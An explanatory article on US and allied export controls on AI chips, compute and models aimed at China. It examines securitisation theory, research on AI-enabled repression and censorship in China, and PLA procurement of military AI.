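# Restricting Authoritarian States' Access to AI: The Security Case and Its Critics

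## What is being restricted, and what it means to treat AI as a security matter

Since 2022 the United States and some of its allies have restricted access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for China and several other rival states. The restrictions began with specialised computer chips and the machines that make them. The United States has since extended them to computing power rented over a network and, in one episode in 2026, to AI models themselves. The governments imposing the restrictions cite security, arguing that authoritarian governments would use advanced AI for repression, weapons and hacking, and to gain a lasting advantage in power. Critics answer that this reasoning protects commercial interests, that governments apply it selectively, or that it feeds an arms race.

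### Export controls, compute and frontier models

An export control is a legal rule that forbids the transfer of goods, software or technology to certain countries, users or uses, or requires a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls. Many of the controlled goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military or security uses. For example, a laboratory can use an advanced chip to search for new drugs, and an army can use the same chip to train a system that picks targets.

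US regulations define "export" broadly. Under *Part 730*, the general introduction to the regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company exports technology when it demonstrates it to a foreign national inside the United States. The regulations also cover some goods that never enter the United States, if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, so US rules can bind a chip factory in Asia. But only a small share of the exports covered by the regulations need a licence. BIS can require one because of what the item is, where it is going, what it will be used for or who will receive it. Its Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence.

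Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training is the long and costly process that sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Running the finished model also takes compute, every time someone gives it a task. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini as examples in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of what export controls mean for countries without such models. By their estimate, keeping up with the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before.

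A government that wants to keep a rival away from the frontier of AI can withhold three things: chips and the machines that make them, remote access to chips, and models. Remote access means using chips in another country's data centre over a network, without taking possession of them. A government can withhold models by barring foreign users from a company's service or by forbidding the transfer of the models' parameters.

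Washington restricted chips first because of who supplies them. American firms accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with Nvidia's chips alone at 67 per cent, according to *Beyond Chips*, a briefing from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute. The United States, Europe and Japan produce 89 per cent of chipmaking equipment by value. China is well placed in the other ingredients of AI, such as data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, so compute is one of the few areas where outsiders have leverage.

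The United States has both tightened and loosened its restrictions since 2019, when the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List. In October 2022 the Biden administration moved from restricting single companies to restricting whole classes of technology, with controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, which it tightened in 2023 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The second Trump administration rescinded a near-global licensing rule of January 2025. In August 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the stronger H200 there, again for a payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs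 on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models. As of December 2026, the newest restriction was a rule on remote access, in force since 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

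### What securitisation means

Officials cite national security to explain these steps, often without elaborating. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), warns that someone might exploit sensitive technology "in ways that threaten U.S. national security" but does not specify those ways.

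Scholars of international relations use the word "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a grave threat that justifies measures outside ordinary political debate. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the idea in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They built on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people sometimes act by speaking, as when someone marries by saying "I do" at a wedding. They argued that an official who calls something a threat to national security is likewise claiming a right to act, as well as describing the threat.

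*Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, describes the usual sequence. A securitising actor, typically someone with authority such as a political leader, declares to an audience that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", which is often the state but can be an economy, a national identity or an ecosystem. If the audience accepts this declaration, the actor gains room for exceptional measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the declaration alone is only a "securitising move", which can fail. People ordinarily argue about an issue under the normal rules of politics, but after a successful move, those who handle the issue can claim that these rules are too slow or too weak.

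It is not always obvious who counts as the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, citing Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not win over the public, but he won Parliament's agreement, which was enough to go ahead.

A speech by Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, shows how far the scheme fits AI. He gave it on 16 September 2022, a few weeks before the first broad chip controls. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most and called leadership in each "a national security imperative". He warned of "a competitor that is determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". He also dropped the "sliding scale" approach, under which the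 United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

The actor is Sullivan, speaking for the White House. The referent object is America's technological lead and, through it, the country's security. His audience extended beyond the people at the technology summit where he spoke. The administration did not need a vote in Congress to begin, because BIS could write new rules under existing law. It depended more on cooperation from the companies that would lose sales, and from Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms make much of the chipmaking equipment and whose governments later negotiated matching controls.

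Sullivan's policy fits the definition least well on exceptional measures. He suspended no law, promised industry a chance to comment, and used export licensing, which is decades old. He also did not say that the nation's survival was at stake. But he changed the aim of the licensing system from staying "a couple of generations ahead" to keeping "as large of a lead as possible." That is a larger change than it may appear, because the new aim, unlike the old one, gives officials no point at which to stop adding controls.

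Whether this amounts to securitisation depends on the version of the theory. The 1998 definition requires a break with normal politics. Balzacq has since proposed a broader definition that requires only a policy tailored to the threat, whether or not the policy is exceptional. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) describes a lasting division of the field into "philosophical" and "sociological" interpretations. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is closer to the textbook case. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, interprets the order as part of a shift in which a small group decides who may use frontier models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

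The theory describes how officials present a threat and what follows when others accept it, but Baele and Thomson say it sets aside whether the threat is real. Officials can persuade people of a threat whether or not it exists. In 2003 a majority of Americans accepted that Saddam Hussein held usable stocks of weapons of mass destruction, though he had none. RUSI grants that frontier AI warrants security attention in some respects, but objects to the way a few people are deciding the matter.

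Calling an issue "securitised" still tends to imply criticism. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to see issues return to ordinary political bargaining, because emergency talk leaves less room for dissent, although other scholars reply that some problems, such as climate change, deserve the urgency. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds the impulse to securitise AI in all three, with Chinese policy treating threats as challenges to social stability and national development. Showing that Washington has securitised AI therefore helps describe how it makes decisions, but judging whether the restrictions are justified requires examining the argument for them.

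### The security case as four claims

Officials seldom set the whole argument out in one place. In full, it needs four claims:

1. These governments would use advanced AI for serious harm.
2. Their capability depends on inputs that others control.
3. Withholding the inputs delays them materially.
4. The delay is worth its costs, including the rival's response.

The case fails if any one of them fails. For example, even if a government is as dangerous as officials fear, restricting its access to an item would be pointless if it could make the item domestically.

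US Vice President JD Vance made the first claim at the 2025 Paris AI summit, when he warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to "strengthen their military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). But the argument works only if the harm depends on the *advanced* AI that the controls affect. A police force that already recognises faces well enough with older chips loses little if it can't get the newest ones.

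The second claim starts out strong for chips and chipmaking machines, given the market shares above. It is weaker for models, at least against China, because Woodward and Rogoyski count China as one of two states that produce frontier models. Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A country with no frontier developer of its own is far more exposed to a cut-off.

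Whether a delay is long enough to count as "material" is a matter of judgement, and it depends on what the other side does with the time. The American Action Forum, which broadly favours controls, expects them to slow China but not stop it. It draws on the example of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, the Western body that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Those controls delayed adversaries but did not prevent them from getting the technology. Smuggling, gaps between allies' rules and more efficient use of older chips all shorten the delay.

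The last of the four claims is the easiest to leave out. American firms bear compliance costs and may lose market share, and the rival can respond. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025 BIS dropped new licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, concludes that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals and have "clearly accelerated" China's long-standing drive to make its own chips. If that drive succeeds, the second claim will fail too, because China will no longer depend on others for the inputs. Defenders of the controls have a partial answer. China adopted a policy in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030, well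 before the controls, so only the acceleration should count against them.

The argument needs all four claims to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The answer can also differ from one restriction to the next, because good evidence for keeping advanced chips from China does not by itself support keeping a chatbot from users in Brazil.

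Another argument for restriction does not need all four claims. A democracy might refuse to sell the tools of repression simply to avoid taking part in it, even if another supplier would sell them instead. Sullivan's speech touches on this when he mentions efforts to align export controls with human rights objectives. This argument about complicity supports refusing particular buyers and uses more readily than it supports holding a whole country back.

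Sullivan's main argument was the strategic one, and it shows what the language of threat can leave out. He gave the first claim only a few phrases, about military modernisation and about competitors turning American technology "against us or their own people". For the third he offered the example of Russia, where he said sanctions had forced the army to use chips from dishwashers in its equipment. But Russia was at war and under exceptionally broad restrictions, so its experience is little guide to how long China would need to catch up in AI. He did not discuss what controls might cost American firms or how China might respond to them.

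## How AI strengthens repression

Officials who warn about authoritarian governments using AI usually mention repression. Most of the evidence comes from China, where public records of police purchases let researchers see what the authorities buy and, to some extent, what effect it has.

### Why rulers need other people's help

To repress a population, a ruler needs people to follow suspects, read letters, keep files, decide who is dangerous and make arrests. In 1989 East Germany had some 16 million people, and its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and roughly twice as many informers. Such people cost money, and any of them may ignore what they see, take a bribe, warn a friend or refuse an order. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. Other commanders obeyed and the protests ended in a massacre, but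 rulers cannot be sure that refusals will stay so rare.

AI can take over part of this work. Cameras, phones and websites collect the data. Facial-recognition software matches an image to a name, which once required an officer who knew the face. Other software links the name to journeys, contacts and purchases, and ranks people by the risk they seem to pose. Language models can flag posts and messages to delete or report. The state still needs police officers to make arrests and guards to run prisons, but it needs fewer people to identify targets.

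*The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), gives an example from the 2022 "White Paper" protests against China's Covid-19 lockdowns. The authorities tracked down even protesters who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again.

Automation also leaves officials less room for mercy. A clerk can protect a dissident by losing a file, but that is harder when software compiles the list and records who ignored it. This is part of AI's appeal to the leadership. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND report by Mei and Jake Rinaldi (2026), describes AI as a workaround for a fragmented bureaucracy. Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that carry it out, and AI platforms could give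 the centre a better view. The report also warns that the effort may create new weaknesses. A ruler who relies on software still relies on programmers, contractors and analysts, and an error in a central system can spread to every police station that uses it.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether the technology does what rulers hope. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 that police and other public security bodies had awarded to makers of facial-recognition AI.

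When unrest in a Chinese prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Unrest may not have caused the increase, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force. To test this, economists used the weather, which can affect whether people gather but is outside police control. An algorithm picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Weather alone predicted little, but it helped predict where unrest would occur on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way also led to more purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

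It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so places with a lot of it may have a lot of unrest even if the technology is effective. Beraja and colleagues got round this by asking how strongly unrest-prone weather raised unrest in places with more or less AI. In simplified form, their equation is:

unrest = *a* × (AI stock) + *b* × (unrest-prone weather) + *c* × (weather × AI stock) + controls

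Here *b* is the effect of the weather in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, and *c* is the change in that effect for each extra standard deviation of AI. The estimates were about 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*, so one standard deviation more AI cut the effect of unrest-prone weather by a quarter (0.23 ÷ 0.92). Where police had also bought surveillance cameras, the effect at least halved. Cameras alone made no such difference, which fits the argument about labour, since footage is of little use to the police until people or software review it.

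The figure of a quarter is uncertain, since the standard error implies a range from almost nothing to about a half. Prefectures with more AI may also differ in other ways that keep protests down, because the amount of AI they own, unlike the weather, is not random. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect, which counts against the idea that well-run, modern local governments have fewer protests anyway. Past unrest did not explain the pattern either, and the pattern held when the economists accounted for police hiring. These checks make the causal explanation the most likely one, though they cannot rule out every alternative.

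The same data show AI replacing labour. A year after buying AI, police departments hired significantly fewer people and assigned a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. The departments needed fewer officers on the street but still needed people to interpret the software's output.

Repression also helped the industry. The study followed firms after their first contract with a public security body in a prefecture that had recently seen above-median unrest. Within two years they had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6 per cent. Around half of the additional products were for commercial customers. The likelihood that a firm began exporting roughly tripled, but only about 1 per cent of firms with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. Beraja and colleagues argue that this can become a cycle in which AI helps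 the regime keep control and the regime's purchases improve the AI. Foreign restrictions do not reduce the regime's demand for AI, and may leave more of it to Chinese firms.

They describe AI as one part of the Chinese state's power to coerce, alongside the police, the courts and the party, and do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on it. Their result is about facial recognition in the 2010s, before the broad chip controls and before police had language models.

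### The trade in surveillance AI

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the same team (Beraja, Kao and colleagues), examines 1,636 cross-border deals for this technology from 2008 to 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import surveillance AI than their purchases of other advanced technology, such as robots, would suggest. They also leaned towards China as a supplier. In absolute terms, however, strong democracies bought more:

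| Average deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

These averages show who buys from whom, but not why. A government may choose a Chinese system because it wants to suppress dissent, or because the system is cheap and comes with a loan.

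The study's better evidence of cause comes from the timing of imports. Autocracies and weak democracies imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Their imports had not already been rising faster beforehand, they did not buy more of China's other advanced technology in those years, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. This suggests the unrest prompted the purchases.

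The study also found that these imports coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but this correlation doesn't establish that Chinese exports make countries less free. A president tightening control may buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year, and might have weakened the courts without the cameras. The study does support the claim that worried autocrats go to China for surveillance technology.

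The data also have limits. They come largely from company announcements and news reports, and they count a deal for one building the same as a deal for a whole city. American firms may also not disclose sales to unpopular governments, although the researchers found much the same difference between China and other exporters when they excluded the United States. Even if American firms refused to sell, these buyers would still have many other suppliers.

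### What language models add

Police can use facial recognition to identify people. Language models can also process what people write and say, and the files officials keep on them.

Ryan and colleagues first tested for censorship by showing 200 images to four Chinese models and two American ones. They asked each model to describe each image and explain its significance in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Most of the images related to subjects likely to trigger censorship, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, the 2019 Hong Kong protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The rest were harmless images for comparison.

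Through Alibaba's cloud service, its Qwen model answered fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts with sensitive images. Through an American host, it answered 98 per cent in English, 80 per cent in Simplified Chinese and 65 per cent in Traditional Chinese. Some of the censorship therefore comes from filters that the host adds, and some is probably in the model's parameters and would therefore remain in downloaded copies. Chinese models that did answer tended to leave things out. Shown pictures of Tiananmen, they avoided words such as "crackdown" and were more likely to mention order and unity. ChatGPT was sometimes evasive too. It would not name China's former president Hu Jintao from a photograph, probably because of a privacy rule, so a refusal does not by itself prove political control.

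The test shows how models answer users, and those answers reflect what the state demands of the companies. A Chinese national standard requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions on forbidden topics. A companion set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

Companies must also censor their users, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance now sell other firms software that scans posts and deletes banned ones within seconds. But after reviewing more than 100 job advertisements for censors, Ryan and colleagues concluded that companies still need people to catch satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what counts as sensitive.

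Police are using language models to combine the data they already collect. Several Chinese cities run "City Brains", operations centres that combine feeds from cameras, sensors and public services. Hangzhou added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its centre in February 2025, and that month a county police bureau in Gansu province described using DeepSeek to analyse suspects' movements. Hong Kong announced plans for an AI City Brain in September 2026, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that alerts police as an incident begins and uses recordings of incidents it missed to improve its detection. Institutions across China have proposed similar systems that would draw on street cameras, satellites, social media and reports from social services.

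In the courts, AI reduces officials' discretion as well as their workload. Shanghai's prosecutors have a system that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the system recommends pursuing, or to ask for probation where it recommends prison, must explain why and fill in an approval form. Prosecutors who agree with the system do not seem to have to do this. Defence lawyers cannot examine the data or the algorithm. Since Chinese courts already convict more than 99 per cent of defendants, the system probably affects the speed and severity of punishment more than the verdict. A similar system in Anhui province reportedly cut the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70 per cent.

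Chinese prisons are also trying AI. A prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial-recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who appeared angry, and the prison authorities in Fujian said they were using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates from their communications, family background and risk assessments.

Much of this evidence comes from officials and companies describing their own products, and both have reasons to exaggerate. Ryan and colleagues did not check the claims in detail, and they warn that some of the capabilities may be marketing. Their evidence is more reliable about what the authorities want than about how well the technology works.

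The Chinese state is funding AI models to monitor communication in Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian because commercial models are weak in these languages, which few companies stand to make money from. CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, a 2026 interview with Fergus Ryan, names a state-funded laboratory at Minzu University among the developers. The models are meant to scan text, audio and video for dissent, religious activity and the promotion of minority culture. Until now, that work has required people who speak the language, who often belong to the group under surveillance and may sympathise with it.

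*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) concludes that this ability is weaker than many people assume. The law, which took effect in mid-2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of the classroom and forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce rules this broad. Yet commercial models wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian when they should have refused. The police may have better tools than the public, but Lopez and Ottinger found that the state's progress with these languages had not reached commercial models.

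### Xinjiang and the 2019 Entity List additions

The Chinese authorities tried out their most intrusive surveillance in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants and gives people risk scores. Police can then detain people for patterns in their behaviour, without evidence of a particular crime, according to CIVICUS's interview. Early versions wrongly classed some people as high-risk, but Ryan and colleagues report that police had orders to follow the system without question.

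The United States responded with an export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, published on 9 October 2019, listed 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were government bodies, among them Xinjiang's public security bureau and 18 of its local branches. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial-recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the voice-recognition firm iFlyTek.

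The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the step by saying that the organisations had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance (WorldECR, 2019). Its formal legal finding was broader, that they were acting against the "foreign policy interests" of the United States (BIS, 2019). Baker McKenzie's *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations* (2019) describes the step as apparently the first of its kind. The licence requirement covered even ordinary goods that usually need no licence.

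The complicity argument can justify listings like these even if they don't slow China's AI industry. The listings apply to the organisations accused of abuse and don't restrict Chinese hospitals and universities.

The results are less encouraging if the aim was to weaken repression. By October 2024, five years after its listing, iFlyTek had its language model in 89 Chinese judicial bodies, including 28 courts. It also developed the system that Shanghai uses to handle criminal cases. Hikvision and Dahua remain important suppliers of surveillance cameras at home and abroad. A firm can therefore lose free access to American goods and still supply the Chinese state with surveillance AI, though these firms might have done even better without the restrictions. In the CIVICUS interview, Ryan calls for governments to enforce existing sanctions more rigorously and to block exports of repressive technology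 to authoritarian regimes.

### Would wider restrictions weaken repression?

Limits on advanced chips have probably come too late to restrict facial recognition. Police forces bought the systems studied in *AI-tocracy* between 2013 and 2019. Beraja and colleagues cite an accuracy ranking by a US government agency in which Chinese firms took the top four places. Facial recognition also doesn't need the best chips. An ordinary phone can recognise its owner's face, and searching a database of millions takes more computing power, but far less than training a frontier model. China can make suitable hardware for much of this work, despite its difficulties with the most advanced chips.

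Western companies have nevertheless supplied parts of these systems. Ryan and colleagues write that China's surveillance state "benefited enormously" from these companies' early assistance. The trade data include a 2018 deal in which the German company Bosch provided security equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. Bridges need security in any country, so it can be hard to tell a repressive sale from an ordinary one. Chinese firms also now lead the field, so past dependence on Western suppliers is weak evidence of dependence today.

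Police forces can avoid training a language model, the step that needs the most computing power, by using one that already exists. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a police bureau can run one on its own machines. Language models are therefore a weaker target for restrictions than they appear, even though they need much more computing power.

By a rough calculation, AI could make it much cheaper for a government to read its citizens' messages. If a billion people each send 40 messages a day and a censor can read 4,000 in a shift, reading everything would take ten million censors. Even at $10 a shift, they would cost $100 million a day. If a message averages 20 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), the total is 800 billion tokens a day. A small model that costs ten cents per million tokens could read them all for $80,000, and a model a hundred times as expensive would still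 cost only $8 million. On these assumptions, a government can afford to read everything with a cheap model and use an expensive one only for the messages that the cheap one flags as suspicious.

Defenders of restriction can reply that frontier models would judge this material better than current software does. Human censors are still needed because software misses satire and coded speech, and Uyghur and Tibetan speakers have some protection because it handles their languages badly. Better models could remove both obstacles. They could also compare files, follow up leads and write reports, work that police forces were hiring people to do after buying facial recognition. That would make repression cheaper, extend it to people the police now lack time to investigate, and reduce the number of officials who might refuse to take part. Weber, in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report for the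 National Endowment for Democracy, likewise argues that advanced data technologies could strengthen Beijing's system of control and spread it abroad.

This is a plausible forecast, but the evidence for it is thin. *AI-tocracy* measured the effects of facial recognition, and the ASPI report describes how officials use language models without measuring how much dissent they prevent. It is also unclear whether a lack of chips limits the police. In minority languages, the main obstacles are a lack of commercial interest and a lack of data, and the state is spending money to overcome both. If advanced chips are scarce, the government can also give the security services priority over civilian users.

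A case from 2026 gives more support to limits on the models themselves. According to Human Rights in China, Anthropic disclosed in September that it had disrupted a suspected government-aligned Chinese intelligence operation that had been misusing its Claude models since December 2025. If the suspicion is correct, people working in the Chinese state's interest thought an American frontier model was worth the risk of discovery, even though they could have freely used a capable Chinese one.

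## How AI enters the armed forces of rival states

Armed forces use AI for some of the same work as the police, such as recognising faces and picking out the few messages or images that matter. They also use it to steer weapons and plan operations. These uses need very different amounts of computing power, so chip restrictions affect some far more than others. A small attack drone can find its target with a computer the size of a bank card, while a laboratory simulating a nuclear explosion may need a supercomputer.

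### What military AI does and what it runs on

Like a police force, an army can often download a model and adapt it with its own data instead of training one from scratch. The table therefore shows what each use needs once a model exists. The amounts are rough estimates because armies seldom publish their systems' specifications.

| Use | Example | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence | Finding ships in satellite images, translating documents | Small vision models, medium-sized language models | A few servers, more for large archives |
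| Choosing targets | Following a vehicle across radar and video | Small specialised models | A server or a vehicle's own computer |
| Steering drones | Homing in on a target after losing radio contact | Very small vision models | A module costing a few hundred dollars |
| Planning and logistics | Comparing routes, predicting demand for spare parts | Conventional software, sometimes with a language model | Ordinary servers |
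| Supporting command | Summarising reports and suggesting options | Large language models, perhaps frontier models | Several advanced chips or more |
| Simulation and weapons design | Modelling the airflow around a missile | Physics software, often without AI | Large clusters or supercomputers |

Satellites and drones produce more images than analysts can examine, so a vision model marks the ones that may show a ship or a missile launcher. The model can be small because it does only this task. Finding submarines is harder because software has to learn what the ocean normally sounds like before it can detect anything unusual, which means processing data on noise, temperature and salinity over large areas. Such projects need a lot of storage and computing power but don't need a frontier model. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's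 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had asked suppliers for both for this kind of work.

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three. Vision models can do much of this work when combined with software that matches a radar echo to a vehicle on video. Targeting usually requires better data than general surveillance, but a program that tracks a tank needs little information about anything else.

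Drones have the tightest hardware limits. An enemy can jam the radio link to an operator or a data centre, so the software that guides the last part of an attack has to run on board. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, can draw 700 watts, too much for a small drone, so designers use low-power computers and models small enough to run on them. A swarm also needs software to divide tasks among its drones. In one request, the PLA asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Developers may train such software on huge numbers of simulated flights, which takes far more computing power than the drones carry.

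Claims about AI in military planning need particular care. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their system, built on a DeepSeek model, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters, in an investigation republished by TechCentral, could not verify this. The comparison is odd, because 48 hours would give planners only about 17 seconds per scenario. Conventional simulation software probably did most of the assessing, since the claimed rate is more than 200 scenarios a second.

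The case for using a frontier model is strongest in command, where decision-support systems gather reports, display the situation on a map and suggest what to do. Commanders' questions are open-ended, so a better general-purpose model should give better answers. But narrower tools can also be enough. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russia no longer prioritizes building a single, comprehensive automated command system.

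### The PLA's plan for "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave it modern machines, informatisation connects them through networks and data, and "intelligentisation" adds AI and other new technologies. The PLA is now working on the last two together.

The PLA's doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. Under the concept of "system destruction warfare", it would try to paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. Under a related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", the PLA would use AI to help find the weak points to strike. This helps explain why so many of its requests are for software that combines data from different sensors.

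According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also wants AI in its command posts because it does not trust its officers' decisions and sees software as a way to compensate. That could backfire, since an officer with poor judgement may also be slow to notice when the software is wrong.

### What procurement notices reveal

Doctrine describes what the PLA would like to become. Researchers learn what it is trying to buy by reading its tenders, in which a unit describes what it needs and invites companies to bid. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger set, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese.

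The PLA was looking for AI in every area the study covered, from tracking satellites to making deepfakes. It emphasized countering American strengths, especially submarines and other naval forces. Most of the tenders had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The PLA therefore seems to be trying many ideas cheaply and expecting some to fail.

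A tender is good evidence that a unit wanted something, but poor evidence that anyone supplied it, that it worked or that soldiers now use it. The count of 9,000 also depends on a broad definition of "AI-related", which includes virtual-reality equipment and some factory automation. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings, because the tenders are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually. The PLA does not publish its classified purchases, so its most advanced projects may be missing from the data.

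The Russian drone maker Kronshtadt shows why plans should not be treated as capabilities. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the company has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but she found no public evidence that it ever fielded one. By August 2025, industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

More specific tenders show which models and chips the PLA wants. Reuters found a dozen from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military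 and Public Security Systems* reports that pilot projects for some such systems have begun.

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s, chips that the United States does not allow China to buy. It wanted them to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. The larger model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model and 16 can hold eight copies. A laboratory like this one can do useful work with few enough chips to fit in a car, while companies at the frontier use hundreds of thousands.

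WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an announcement from a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, gives the largest published count of chips. WireScreen examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found over 540 that named a specific AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States has restricted since 2022, appeared in 177 records and the H100 in 58. The A800 and H800, which Nvidia made to comply with the first restrictions, appeared in 70 and 17.

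The word "acquiring" in WireScreen's title overstates what these counts show. The Wire China describes the same 540 records as occasions when the PLA sought particular models, and WireScreen reports failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. But some purchases did go ahead. The National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, awarded a contract worth about $55 million for a cluster of 474 computers. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), based on contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, counts at least 56 restricted American-designed chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. The buyers paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip, and obscured their ties to military and intelligence bodies.

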